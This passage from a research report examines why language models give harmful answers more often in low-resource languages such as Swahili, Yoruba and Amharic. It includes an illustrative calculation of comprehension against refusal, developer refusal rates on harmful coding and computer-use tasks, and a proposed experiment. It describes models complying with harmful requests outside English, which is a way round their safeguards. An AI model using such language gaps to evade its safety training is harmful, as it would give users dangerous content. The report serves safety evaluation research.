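The gap widened slightly in Qwen, entirely because of Swahili, where unsafe replies rose from 17.0 to 39.5 per cent. Without Swahili, Qwen's gap would have narrowed from 34.5 points to 23.5. Because one language out of three can reverse the conclusion about a whole model family, averages over a few languages are a poor basis for claims about scale.

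Results are better for Hebrew. Before the weight editing, the larger Llama-3.2 model gave just over a third as many unsafe replies in Hebrew as the smaller one.

### How better comprehension can increase the harm

The larger Qwen model's unsafe replies in Swahili could be a side effect of its better Swahili, because understanding a language helps a model both recognise harm and give useful answers.

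A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose that a model never refuses a request it does not understand and never gives useful help with one. The share of harmful requests that succeed is then

harmful answers = share understood × (1 − share of those refused)

| Invented model | Understood (%) | Refused when understood (%) | Compliance rate (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
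| Small | 30 | 20 | 94 | 24 |
| Medium | 70 | 40 | 72 | 42 |
| Large | 95 | 90 | 14.5 | 9.5 |

From the small model to the medium one, the compliance rate falls while harmful answers nearly double. Whether safety appears to improve therefore depends on whether a study counts refusals or harmful content. Harmful answers will fall only if the share of understood requests that the model does not refuse shrinks faster than comprehension grows. If comprehension doubles, that share has to fall by more than half.

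The peak would also come at different model sizes in different languages. A model could be past it in Swahili but still approaching it in Tajik, so the next larger model would be safer in Swahili and more dangerous in Tajik.

Real models do not fit the assumptions exactly, but the retrieval tests by Nawal and colleagues point the same way. In low-resource languages, the small models' rate of harmful answers was 71.0 per cent for requests they had understood and 53.7 per cent for the rest. The second rate is probably so high because a model can repeat harmful material from the page without grasping the request. If comprehension rose from 30 to 90 per cent and nothing else changed, the overall rate would go from

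0.3 × 71.0 + 0.7 × 53.7 = 58.9 per cent

to

0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 53.7 = 69.3 per cent

This may be why only the commercial models gave more harmful answers in low-resource languages than in English. They were much safer overall, but their safety had improved most in English, and they understood other languages well enough to turn the retrieved page into a usable answer. A gap between languages may therefore not appear until a model is capable enough to give harmful answers in both.

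### Safety training and developers' own results

Developers change more than the number of parameters when they build a larger model. They may also train it on different text, filter that text differently or spend more effort on safety training, and any of these could change refusals in Yoruba. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Gemma-3-27B refused more harmful prompts in Kannada than in English, while Qwen3-32B refused fewer. The two models are similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

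Tests of Anthropic's recent models suggest that refusal depends heavily on training even when language is not the issue. Anthropic (2026) gave each model 61 coding requests that break the company's usage policy, such as requests to write malware, and ran each one ten times. It also gave the models control of a computer and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

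| Model | Harmful coding requests | Harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5 | 87.5 |

Haiku 5.5 is the small model of its generation, and Anthropic describes it as much less capable than Opus 5.5 at AI research, yet it refused slightly more of both kinds of request. The 3-point difference may be chance, as there were only 61 different coding requests, but there is no sign that refusals rise steadily with capability. Refusals rose much more between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. The newer model also helped with 98.9 per cent of permitted security requests, up from 88.7 per cent, so it had become more selective and was not just refusing more often.

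These figures do not settle anything about low-resource languages, because Anthropic's public summary gives only one refusal rate per test for each model, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and does not name the languages of the requests. A single rate can hide a large gap between languages. If 1 per cent of the requests on a test were in Swahili and the model went from refusing all of them to refusing none, the overall rate would fall by only 1 percentage point.

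The academic results that are broken down by language mostly come from older commercial models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A useful breakdown from a developer would need to name its low-resource languages. It would also need to cover tasks with tools as well as single questions, because Sonnet 4's gap in Swahili appeared only when it could fetch web pages.

### Separating size from data and safety training

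A better experiment would vary size, text and safety training independently. Researchers could start with the base versions of an open family, before any safety training, in at least four sizes that had learned from the same text. They would then make four versions of each:

1. English safety training only.
2. The same training with some of the refusals translated into Yoruba and Amharic.
3. Additional ordinary text in Yoruba and Amharic, followed by English safety training only.
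4. Both the additional text and the translated refusals.

With four sizes, this makes 16 models. Every model would get the same number of safety examples, so that those given translated examples would not receive more training. A control with additional English text would show whether any improvement came from more training in general.

For each model, the researchers would take the same five measurements used in a single language to distinguish weak recognition from a failure to act on recognition. They would have even more reason here to count harmful answers separately from refusals, because both can rise as comprehension improves.

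| Result as size increases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Probe scores and selective refusals both rise with English safety training alone | Better comprehension improves recognition, and the English refusal mechanism responds to it |
| Probe scores rise, but refusals rise only with translated examples | Recognition improves with size, but acting on it needs safety training in the language |
| Neither rises without additional text | The shortage of text limits the model at every size |
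| Refusals rise equally for harmful and harmless prompts | Larger models are readier to refuse but no better at telling the prompts apart |

Closing the gap could easily require different things in different languages. Yoruba might need more training text, while Swahili might need only a few translated refusals. A result found in models with up to 14 billion parameters also might not hold at 70 billion.

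The experiment would be expensive, mostly because of the largest models, but starting from existing base models would avoid the cost of training them from scratch. Harrasse and colleagues trained a set of small models on controlled mixtures of languages. Those models are probably too small to follow instructions reliably, let alone refuse selectively, so a test of refusal would have to start at around a billion parameters. Researchers would also need to know how much Yoruba and Amharic text the base models were trained on, which developers rarely publish.
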